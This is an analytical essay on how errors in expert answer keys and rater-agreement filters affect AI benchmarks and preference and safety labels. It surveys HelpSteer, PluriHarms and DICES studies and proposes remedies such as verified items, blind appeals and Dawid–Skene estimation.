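The best recent evidence about expert answer keys comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test AI models. A model takes a benchmark much as a candidate takes an entry test.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* One benchmark consisted of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by specialists. The physicists examined the 98 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked incorrect, and found a fault in the question or its reference answer in 86 of them. Not all 86 had a wrong reference answer, as some questions were ambiguous or omitted a necessary assumption. In another benchmark, which had 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, 29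 questions needed repair and one could not be repaired.

The results are close to what the formula for independent errors would predict. On all three sets of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, but their scores rose a great deal. On the 50-question benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61% to 87%. The original key was good enough to rank these three models but not to judge them against a fixed cutoff of 80%.

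*Whose Gold?* (2026) also found a stable ranking when it compared the preferences of experts and crowd workers over answers from six AI models. Under the study's main rule for breaking ties, the two groups favoured opposite answers on 29.8% of items, but their preferences produced the same ranking of the models. The two experts who judged each item disagreed with each other half the time, so the choice of rule affected the results, and one of the five rules tried changed the ranking.

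Rankings are less stable when some systems share the key's mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined tests in which AI systems turn ordinary questions into database queries. The systems' ranking on the corrected items correlated only weakly with their original ranking. The detailed results for two systems, CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B, include nine questions on which the original key marked CHESS wrong and SFT CodeS-15B right. Both results reversed after reviewers corrected the reference query and, in some cases, the question too. On these questions, CHESS was in Candidate B's position and SFT CodeS-15B in Candidate S's. SFT CodeS-15B may have learned from examples with similar mistakes, though the results don't establish this.

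The error rate varies widely between answer keys. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports that the developers removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items in their benchmark sets. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a set about culture to 18.2% in a medical one. An expert panel for *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic scholarship, re-examined 462 suspicious questions and corrected 112. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found wrong answers in the key for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam.

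Reference labels based on a written policy can be wrong too, because the people or programs that produce them may misapply it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark on tax rules whose instructions don't allow a certain amount to fall below zero. The program that calculated the reference answers omitted this rule at one step, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers. A candidate who followed the instructions would have lost marks on those items.

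Candidates could easily share some of these errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes answer keys that treated depreciation and percentage growth as if the value changed by the same amount each year. People who make this common mistake would have scored better on those questions than someone who understood compound growth. The expert reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

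These audits probably underestimate shared errors, because most of them started from cases of disagreement. Ansari and colleagues checked the Humanity's Last Exam questions only where the model's answer differed from the key. *Jais 3* checked items that at least one strong model had apparently got wrong, and acknowledges that this misses defects in items that every model answered "correctly".

B disagrees with the key on 19 items, and an audit of those items would find all 15 of the key's errors. S disagrees on only ten, each time because S made a mistake. An organisation that had hired only people like S could investigate all their disagreements and conclude that its key had no errors.

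### What could break the loop

The easiest step is to review the answers of candidates who failed. If someone does very well on undisputed items but repeatedly contradicts the key on one kind of item, an independent expert should examine those items before the organisation sends a rejection. This review would make B easy to spot, along with any wrong label that many candidates contradict. Field validation finds errors peculiar to a panel in the same way. Neither method works if most candidates share the panel's mistake.

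Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave AI models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. A tester could give similar pairs to the incumbents. But people with a firm misconception will accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers will be consistent but wrong.

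Replacing the incumbents has less effect than expected because the replacements have usually passed the incumbents' test. Suppose only 30% of applicants misjudge coded threats. Three applicants picked at random before the test would mislabel 22% of such items by majority vote, while three certified applicants would mislabel 44%. An organisation that wants fresh views should therefore collect some labels from newcomers before screening them, although unscreened people will usually be less careful on everything else.

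A new test can also preserve an old standard, as NIOSH intended when it planned to match the new B Reader exam's results to those of the old exam.

Bringing in people with different training may help, though the evidence from AI models is not encouraging. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models from different developers' families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). They still accepted the same false claims almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%), because each model's error rate mattered more than the similarity between the two. People may differ more than these models do, but an organisation should look for newcomers who are accurate as well as different.

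Outside evidence is the strongest remedy because it doesn't depend on what the existing experts believe. A second panel that studies the same material without seeing the first panel's answers is only a partial substitute. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI in dentistry, stresses that a reference can be independent of the answers under test and still be inaccurate. Two panels may both miss an infection that doesn't show on the X-ray, but a tissue sample could reveal it.

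An organisation can learn a lot from a small number of outside checks if it chooses the items at random and includes those on which everyone agreed. If 5% of its reference labels are wrong, checking 50 at random gives a 92% chance of finding at least one error. The outside evidence needs checking too. Tanomkiat and colleagues excluded 49 X-rays from their analysis because the laboratory results were wrong.

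## Do these tests entrench errors in AI preference and safety labels?

Agreement tests probably entrench some errors, but nobody has measured how often. Studies of real labels show that removing raters who disagree can change which requests count as harmful, and that much of the disagreement in preference data is about taste. They rarely show that the removed raters were right. Most of these studies also examine filters that compare working raters with one another. An entry test compares candidates with incumbents instead, but it penalises disagreement in the same way.

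### Mistakes, values and policies

Suppose the incumbents wrongly label a message harmless because they don't recognise a slur in it, while a candidate who knows the word labels it harmful. If the test rejects this candidate and passes people who don't know the slur either, it entrenches the error, and the new evaluators' labels will train a safety filter to let the slur through. Something similar may happen with regional knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that people from a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may label the same depictions "representative".

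Preferences are different because a candidate can disagree with the incumbents without making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two chatbot answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. If the incumbents like the long answer, rejecting a candidate who likes the short one makes the raters less representative of users, but the remaining raters' labels still correctly record what they preferred. The error comes later, if the developer treats those labels as evidence of what users in general want.

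A candidate may also reject a policy that the company is entitled to set. Suppose the policy forbids a chatbot from stating prescription drug doses, and a nurse labels answers that state them as acceptable because she thinks patients are safer with the information. Even if the rule is bad, "breaks the policy" is still the correct label. The company would create an error only if it later presented these labels as a measure of harm, for example in a public benchmark.

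The slur, the necklace and the drug doses each count as one lost point in an agreement score, so evidence that a filter removes dissenters does not yet show that it entrenches errors.

### Consistent raters and higher harm scores

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used two existing datasets to examine how selecting for consistency would change safety labels. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests, many of them chosen because they were borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful).

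Some raters clearly had no settled view on what they were rating, so removing those ratings does not exclude anyone's opinion. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

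It is less clear how common such ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues count a rater as inconsistent when their scores for two similar items differ by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). An appendix reports 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger set of comparisons. The PluriHarms comparisons involve only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. By the appendix's classification, the rater correctly gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. By a stricter count, 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) were seriously inconsistent.

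Ghafouri and colleagues also measured consistency by dividing the variation in each rater's scores for requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in that rater's scores for randomly chosen requests. By this measure, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, which is strong for data about individual people.

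This measure doesn't test whether people give the same answer twice, though, and it may penalise good judgement. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, according to how dangerous they are, and another scores all five 90. If their scores for other topics are equally spread out, the first rater will look much less consistent. Since PluriHarms contains requests at many levels of harm, some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been distinguishing between those levels.

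The researchers then simulated small labelling teams by repeatedly drawing five raters and labelling a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the labels of 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11 labels. The paper's summary instead gives 18.6% as the share of majority labels that change when inconsistent raters are filtered out. That is close to the share one gets by adding the 17 and the 11, but the 11 come from keeping only the inconsistent raters, which no developer would do on purpose.

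Even 11% is a lot for a filter that many developers would regard as routine quality control. A developer who selected raters for this kind of consistency would probably get stricter harm labels without intending to. The study can't establish whether the stricter labels are better, because these requests have no known correct answers. It found that raters' demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily use those traits to tell which raters the filter would remove.

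### Keeping the raters who agree most

The chip company NVIDIA has built some of the best-documented preference datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American raters engaged through Scale AI scored chatbot answers for helpfulness and four other qualities. At first, the raters' weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465.

Kappa rose to 0.706 after several changes. The team clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, and reviewers checked the labels. Scale AI removed labels from raters who consistently disagreed with others. Three people scored each answer, and two more did so if the first three scores were more than two points apart on the five-point scale. The team then kept the three scores that agreed most. Dropping the samples on which these three scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, raised kappa to 0.791. Altogether,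 about half of the annotations were left out of the dataset.

Some of this increase would have happened even if the raters had answered at random. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three always match, so keeping only the three closest answers would produce perfect agreement from guesswork. The effect is smaller here, because answers had 3.41 raters on average and the scale had five points. Clearer guidelines presumably improved the labels too, but the published figures don't separate better judgement from the removal of disagreement, so 0.791 is weak evidence of how well people agree about helpfulness.

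*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used a similar rule for more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the final label is that the second answer is better, even though two of the five raters clearly preferred the first. The average of all five scores is 0.4, which rounds to a tie. The team left ties out of reward-model training, so averaging all five scores would have excluded this comparison.

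The HelpSteer3 team attributes its final weighted kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and samples with high disagreement. It excluded the high-disagreement samples because they suggested that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The HelpSteer2 paper also acknowledges that some differences reflect personal preference rather than misunderstanding. Both teams knew they were removing some legitimate disagreement and accepted this to get cleaner training data.

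### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels that HelpSteer2's builders had excluded. Raters preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Three of the researchers looked for possible causes of disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out a few less common categories.

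| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors in an answer are the most likely source of outright mistakes by raters, since one person may notice a false statement that another misses. These errors in answers contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. If an agreement filter removes people who like short answers, it could strengthen the preference for long ones, which developers already have to watch for.

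The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6). A rater who chose the shorter answer because it was quicker to read makes the same choice as one who prefers brevity. The true share of mistakes could therefore be higher than the table shows.

Even without filtering, training a reward model can lose this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined labels. It scored its preferred answer 1.57 points above the alternative on pairs where raters had agreed, and 1.22 points above it where their preferences had diverged. Training on the individual labels instead did not solve the problem. A standard reward model may therefore treat the most common taste as correct, even if a developer recruits people with varied tastes.

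### Safety ratings by demographic group

Disagreement about safety is partly related to who the raters are. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between people and a Google chatbot about sensitive topics. In that analysis, white men were more likely than others to rate the conversations safe, while Latinx and multiracial raters rated more of them unsafe.

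In PluriHarms, more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, while people who used social media more or had more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits and the raters' psychological profiles explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when interactions between traits were included. Features of the requests explained 27%. A project that accepts only people with degrees, as several do, may therefore get more lenient harm labels, but the effect is probably small.

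These differences could make an agreement test reject more people from one group than another, depending on who wrote the reference labels and how many borderline items the test contains. If lenient incumbents wrote the labels, candidates who have experienced a lot of online abuse would tend to score lower. Those candidates may be oversensitive, or they may recognise abuse that the incumbents miss. Rejecting them would entrench an error only in the second case, and the data don't show which case is true.

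An organisation can't solve this just by recruiting a fixed number of people from each group. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater in DICES-350 agreed with GPT-4, and found that agreement often varied as much among raters of the same race and gender as across the whole sample. A demographically balanced panel could still consist entirely of people who passed because they think like the incumbents.

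### Guessing what the client wants

Candidates can pass without sharing the incumbents' views if they can predict those views. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at seven AI and human-computer interaction conferences. They describe what they call "performative alignment", in which the threat of not being paid makes workers in poorer countries suppress their own cultural judgement and guess what the client wants.

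The mechanism is plausible, particularly for an entry test where a few wrong answers can keep someone from getting the job. But the review supports the claim with only a handful of papers and doesn't estimate how many workers do this. It also says that high agreement scores require projects to eliminate people or labels that diverge. That is an overstatement, since clearer instructions can raise agreement without removing anyone.

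Guessing what the developer wants matters more for preference labels than for policy labels, because applying a company's policy mostly means working out what the company wants. A rater who guesses when asked which answer is better gives the developer a copy of its own staff's preferences, which then looks like independent evidence from the public. Neither agreement nor consistency checks would reveal this, because someone who guesses well scores highly on both.

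HelpSteer3 contains a possible sign that raters learn their supplier's habits. Raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm judgements, while those from Translated, which supplied raters for languages other than English, more often called one answer only slightly better. HelpSteer3 suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to be more decisive. Another explanation it offers is that the prompts in other languages were easier, so the answers were closer in quality.

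### The case for requiring agreement

A safety policy is useful only if raters apply it in roughly the same way. Otherwise the label on an answer depends on which rater received it, and a filter trained on such labels may block one user's question and allow another's for no good reason. An entry test should remove people who won't follow the written rule.

Careless raters are also a problem, and they can look just like dissenters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common filters, including one based on each rater's average kappa with the others, could find the unreliable participants in two datasets. The datasets' organisers had already used separate quality checks to identify these participants, who made up 19 of 123 raters in DICES-350 and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowd workers.

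The filters worked only when they removed very few people. On DICES-350, the kappa filter identified unreliable raters best when it removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. On the survey, none of the filters did better than removing nobody. Once they removed more than about 5% of participants, the average answers moved further from those of the reliable raters, because the filters were removing honest people with unusual views.

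Many unreliable raters went undetected because their answers looked normal. Those who were detected tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A strict filter based on percent agreement may keep someone who always clicks "safe" and remove a thoughtful dissenter. The 5% limit doesn't transfer directly to entry tests, since applicants may include many more careless people than a working team does. Including some clearly unsafe items may still help, because a careless candidate will miss them and almost any attentive one will catch them.

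Researchers can use a statistical model to try to separate carelessness from honest disagreement. MACE, one of the filters Fleisig and colleagues tested, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer, assuming that every item has only one. Yu and colleagues used it to choose which crowd workers' labels to discard. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extended MACE so that different groups can have different true answers.

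They simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sincerely disagreed with the majority on some items. MACE's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the truth at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for the new model. As the share of divisive items grew, MACE and the other standard methods lost more of the minority's answers. The simulation favours the new model, though, because every careful member of a group gives the same answer, as the model assumes. The variation that Movva and colleagues found within groups suggests that real groups are much less uniform.

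Filtered data can also train good reward models. After training on HelpSteer2, a model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had only one rater per answer. HelpSteer2 also used newer and more varied answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to filtering.

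RewardBench mostly tests pairs in which one answer is supposed to be clearly better, so it provides little evidence about what happens to minority preferences. The HelpSteer3 team later stopped using it, partly because superficial features, such as the format of mathematical answers, could reveal which answer was correct. On a separate set of older human preference data, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5%, slightly below the same base model trained on any of three other datasets (66.7% to 68.8%). Those older labels may be noisy, but filtering did not clearly help the model predict what other people had preferred.

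### Unscreened raters at OpenAI

OpenAI came closest to comparing screened with unscreened people. Besides the contractors who had passed its entry test, it hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Ouyang and colleagues call this second group held-out labellers because they produced none of the training data.

The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. Its members also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% (±1.3 points) of the time compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened raters. If the entry test had selected people with unusual tastes and InstructGPT had learned those tastes, the unscreened group should have liked its answers less.

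This result is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and when one model is that much better, people with different tastes will prefer the same one. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on inputs where people disagree. OpenAI also designed its screening largely to find people who notice sensitive content, an ability that an overall preference between two models measures poorly.

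The higher agreement among unscreened raters is surprising. The screening may not have improved agreement, or the two groups may have judged different mixes of easy and hard comparisons.

OpenAI also divided its training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Ouyang and colleagues report 69.6% accuracy for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small gap suggests that the reward models had not merely memorised individual raters' habits. But it is weak evidence about the effects of screening, because all five groups had passed the same entry test and any bias they shared would have made the predictions look better.

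None of these studies randomly assigned candidates to different entry cutoffs and then compared the AI models trained on their labels. Such a study may not exist. Ghafouri and colleagues say that even the simpler question of whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model is still open. Claims that entry tests harm or protect AI systems therefore rest on indirect evidence.

### When a language model supplies the reference

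Some projects now use a language model to decide which human annotators to trust. *Auto-Features*, the study of car adverts that removed two of its 44 annotator identities, describes how it did this in unusual detail. Students, mostly taking master's degrees, matched phrases in each advert to a list of that car's features. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash do the same task and compared the results.

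They first checked whether the model was good enough. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.682, while pairs of humans reached 0.641. The human figure comes from only 118 pairs of answers, so the researchers concluded that the model was as reliable as one more annotator and did not claim it was better.

Their preregistered rule was to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people. Too few people had labelled the same items for the rule to flag any. The researchers then removed two identities based only on their poor agreement with the model. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other was an annotator with 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. They replaced all 30 records with the model's own labels.

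The removals look justified. The researchers read every affected record and found obvious misreadings, such as matching the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The 30 records were also less than 1% of the total. It is more worrying that the researchers dropped the requirement for a second, human reference when they found they had too little data to apply it. That requirement was there to protect people who disagreed with the model for good reasons. Agreement between humans and the model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement among humans did not change. The rise was almost inevitable because the people removed had disagreed with the model.

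Errors in labelling car features are easy to catch, because anyone can tell an alarm from a steering wheel. Safety labels often can't be checked this way, and a model's safety judgements can differ from people's in a consistent direction. In the study by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4's safety ratings followed the average human rating more closely than most individual raters' did, so GPT-4 would look like an excellent source of reference labels on an agreement test.

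Yet GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people had rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot gave seemingly harmless advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters, which the human raters were less willing to accept. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people considered safe, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to object to one. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers had almost no relationship to the real differences.

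Newer models may draw these lines differently, but any reference model has to draw them somewhere. If a developer had screened candidates against GPT-4's ratings, people who shared the majority's caution about advice would have lost marks for it. Those who passed would have been more likely to supply labels that taught the next model to be as permissive about advice as GPT-4, and the developer could have called those labels human feedback.

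## How can evaluators be qualified without relying only on incumbents' answers?

The best alternative depends on what the raters will judge. For facts, an organisation can test candidates on items whose answers it has verified without asking the incumbents. For a written policy, it can let candidates contest the reference labels before a judge who doesn't know who gave which answer. For questions of value, it can compare candidates' answers with those of several groups of people. Some statistical methods need no answer key, but none reliably detects a mistake that most raters share.

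### Items with independently verified answers

Breast screening programmes use biopsies to check their test sets, and people who test evaluators of AI outputs have some rough equivalents. They can choose claims that outside evidence settles, such as a drug dose printed in the manufacturer's instructions. They can run code, so no one's opinion is needed when one program crashes and another gives the right output. They can also plant errors, for example by moving the decimal point in a correct dose.

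A planted-error test could start with 40 answers that the tester has checked. The tester inserts one error into each of 20 answers and leaves the other 20 unchanged. Candidates mark each answer as sound or faulty and highlight any error they find. Without the sound answers, a candidate who marked everything faulty would catch every error. The tester then calculates sensitivity and specificity, counting an error as caught only if the candidate highlighted the right place.

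*SafeTutors* used a similar method for the undergraduates who checked its science and maths questions. Each had to correctly classify at least eight of ten test questions, of which five were sound and five had factual errors, ambiguous phrasing or unrealistic difficulty. Six of the seven undergraduates passed. Someone who called every question sound would have scored only five. But outside evidence can settle only the factual errors, since whether a question is too ambiguous or too difficult is partly a matter of opinion.

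Gold items depend on incumbents' judgment if incumbents supply the answers, however well the items are hidden. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes a project that transcribes and translates calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. With only three annotators, a shared mistake would look like consensus, so the project hides three gold recordings in every batch of 30. Doctors, administrators and the most senior annotator supplied the answers. These answer keys measure whether annotators match trusted colleagues, although Khan presents them as a way to find out whether annotators are right. If a doctor mishears "measles" as "malaria", an annotator who heard the word correctly loses marks. The project could get independent items by recording actors reading from a script.

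Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because the rest of the answer often contradicts them. Testers can reduce this problem by using real mistakes that someone later corrected, such as a bug in a program and the change that fixed it. Answers that testers believe are correct may also contain errors they missed, and the most careful candidates then lose marks for finding them. Even a program that passes all its checks can contain an error, because the person who wrote the checks may have forgotten a case.

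The larger limitation is coverage, since a rater who finds every wrong dose may still be a poor judge of whether a reply to a grieving user is kind.

### Blind appeal

Candidates who contradict the reference label are sometimes right, and an appeal gives them a chance to prove it. It could work as follows:

1. The candidate labels the items without seeing the reference labels, and the organisation lists the mismatches.
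2. For each mismatch, the candidate either accepts the reference label or writes a short reason for rejecting it. The incumbents write a reason for their answer in the same format.
3. A judge from outside the panel reads the item and both answers, in random order and without names.
4. The judge chooses one answer, gives a third, or decides that both are defensible.
5. The organisation corrects the key, drops items with two defensible answers, and rescores everyone who took the test.

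*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) used much of this process to check its collection of grammatically labelled sentences. A second annotator reviewed each sentence without knowing who had labelled it, and had to approve or replace every label individually, so skipping a sentence did not count as approving it. A third annotator, also working blind, settled the disagreements, and could choose an answer that neither of the others had given or fix problems that the reviewer had overlooked.

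Other projects give the judge more information. In *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, a senior expert settled serious disagreements after reading the full annotation history. The history may help the expert understand the dispute, but it also makes it easier to defer to whoever has the higher rank. POLLUX offers a still weaker form of appeal, because the supervisors who read candidates' comments had written the reference answers.

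Rescoring everyone after an appeal matters as much as the judge's independence. In the earlier example, Candidate B was right 96% of the time but scored 81%, while Candidate S was right 75% of the time but scored 90%. Suppose both appeal every mismatch to a judge who is right 80% of the time. If the organisation applies each ruling to both candidates, B can expect to finish with about 92% and S with about 79%. With a cutoff of 85%, B would then pass and S would fail, reversing the original results. If the organisation only adds marks for the candidate who won the appeal, both pass.

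*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) proposes a similar rule for students who take conversational exams with an AI examiner. A student who objects that the AI has invented a false premise earns a reward if the instructor confirms the error. The grading system then excludes that premise for everyone who encountered it, including students who were not assertive enough to object.

Khan's project follows the opposite rule and scores each annotator against a frozen copy of the answer key, so a doctor's later edits can't silently change an old score. Annotators have good reason to want this stability, but a frozen key also preserves its mistakes. An organisation can get most of the benefits of both rules by keeping the old copy, publishing a dated correction, and notifying anyone whose result has changed. People like S, who passed because of a wrong reference label, should probably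 take a new test before anyone removes them.

Appeals take time, but many candidates will dispute the same items, and the judge needs to settle each dispute only once. Appeals also favour people who argue well. A judge may recognise the incumbents' answers from their style or vocabulary, so someone should edit both sides' reasons into plain language before the judge reads them.

An appeal can't correct an error that the candidate shares, because nobody disputes it. *OMIBench* partly addressed this by having senior reviewers re-evaluate a random 5% of the annotated items each week, without knowing who had labelled them. Because the sample was random, they also examined items on which everyone had agreed. They would still miss an error that they shared.

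### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their method, intended for patient records, starts with a guess about the true labels, uses it to estimate each rater's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

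In the following example, five raters label eight outputs as unsafe (U) or safe (S). Raters C, D and E are incumbents, and A and B are candidates. The starting guess for each output is the share of raters who labelled it unsafe.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Chance it is unsafe, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | S | U | U | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | U | U | U | S | U | 80% | 97% |
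| 3 | U | U | U | U | S | 80% | 97% |
| 4 | S | S | U | S | S | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | S | S | S | U | S | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | S | S | S | S | U | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | S | S | U | U | U | 60% | 34% |
| 8 | U | U | U | U | U | 100% | 99% |

The first step is to estimate the raters' error rates. The starting chances add up to 4.6 unsafe outputs and 3.4 safe ones. Rater A said "unsafe" on outputs 1, 2, 3 and 8, whose chances of being unsafe add up to 3.4, so A's estimated sensitivity is 3.4/4.6, or 74%. Their chances of being safe add up to 0.6, so A's estimated specificity is 1 − 0.6/3.4, or 82%. B has the same figures. C, D and E also have a sensitivity of 74%, but their specificity is 53%.

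The second step updates the chance that each output is unsafe. It multiplies the overall odds by how much more likely each rater's label would be if the output were unsafe. For output 7,

odds = (4.6/3.4) × (0.26/0.82)² × (0.74/0.47)³ ≈ 0.53

which is a 34% chance. Three of the five raters called output 7 unsafe, but the method now favours "safe", because A and B have been more consistent with the rest of the group. A second round lowers the chance to about 7%. With the incumbents' majority as the answer key, A and B would each have lost a mark on this output.

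Eight outputs are far too few for a real decision. The calculation also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) finds that three raters are enough if each of their labels carries some information. It also notes that the repeated steps may stop short of the best solution, so it is sensible to try several starting guesses.

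Dawid–Skene can work much better than a majority vote when raters differ in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With three raters per item, majority vote scored 0.812 and Dawid–Skene 0.882. With mediocre raters in place of the two bad ones, the scores were 0.854 and 0.887, so the advantage depends partly on having very bad raters to discount.

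### When most raters share an error

Suppose the same five people label eight different outputs. All of them correctly mark outputs 1 to 3 as unsafe and outputs 4 to 6 as safe. Outputs 7 and 8 are coded threats. A and B recognise them, while C, D and E call them safe.

The estimated chance that each threat is unsafe starts at 40%, since two of the five raters said so. It falls to 9% after one round and about 0.1% after two. The method then estimates that C, D and E never make a mistake, and that A and B have a specificity of only 60%. In fact, A and B were right about all eight outputs. An organisation that used these estimates for certification would reject the two best raters for supposedly flagging too much, and would be more confident in the wrong answer than if it had used a simple vote.

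*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a subtler example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes the judges are independent counts that pair's agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and chooses the wrong label, even when it has each judge's correct error rates. The paper proposes modelling which judges tend to agree, which could also help with human evaluators who had the same trainer.

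AI models that answer legal questions often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

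A developer can give weaker raters' labels less weight instead of rejecting those raters. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to preference labels. They estimated how likely each rater was to choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie when each of these was the true preference. A rater's reliability score is the average probability of choosing correctly across the three possible true preferences. The 227 raters in MultiPref, one of the datasets, averaged 0.646, while random guessing would score about 0.33.

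Huang and colleagues then trained language models on the estimated preferences, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. They left out ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref's comparisons under their method and 12% under ordinary averaging. One Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% with standard training to 46.6%. A Qwen model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, but most of the other results improved.

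These results support weighting as a way to train models, but they are weaker evidence that the scores identify good raters. The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so low scorers should get more test items before they are rejected. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a rater. This gave them six "raters" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had labelled. Training improved there too, so better models don't prove that the method measured anyone's ability.

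The method also assumes that every comparison has a true preference. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device and don't claim that one answer is objectively better. Even so, if most raters like long answers, someone who sincerely prefers short ones will get a low reliability score.

Other models change the assumptions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

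P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

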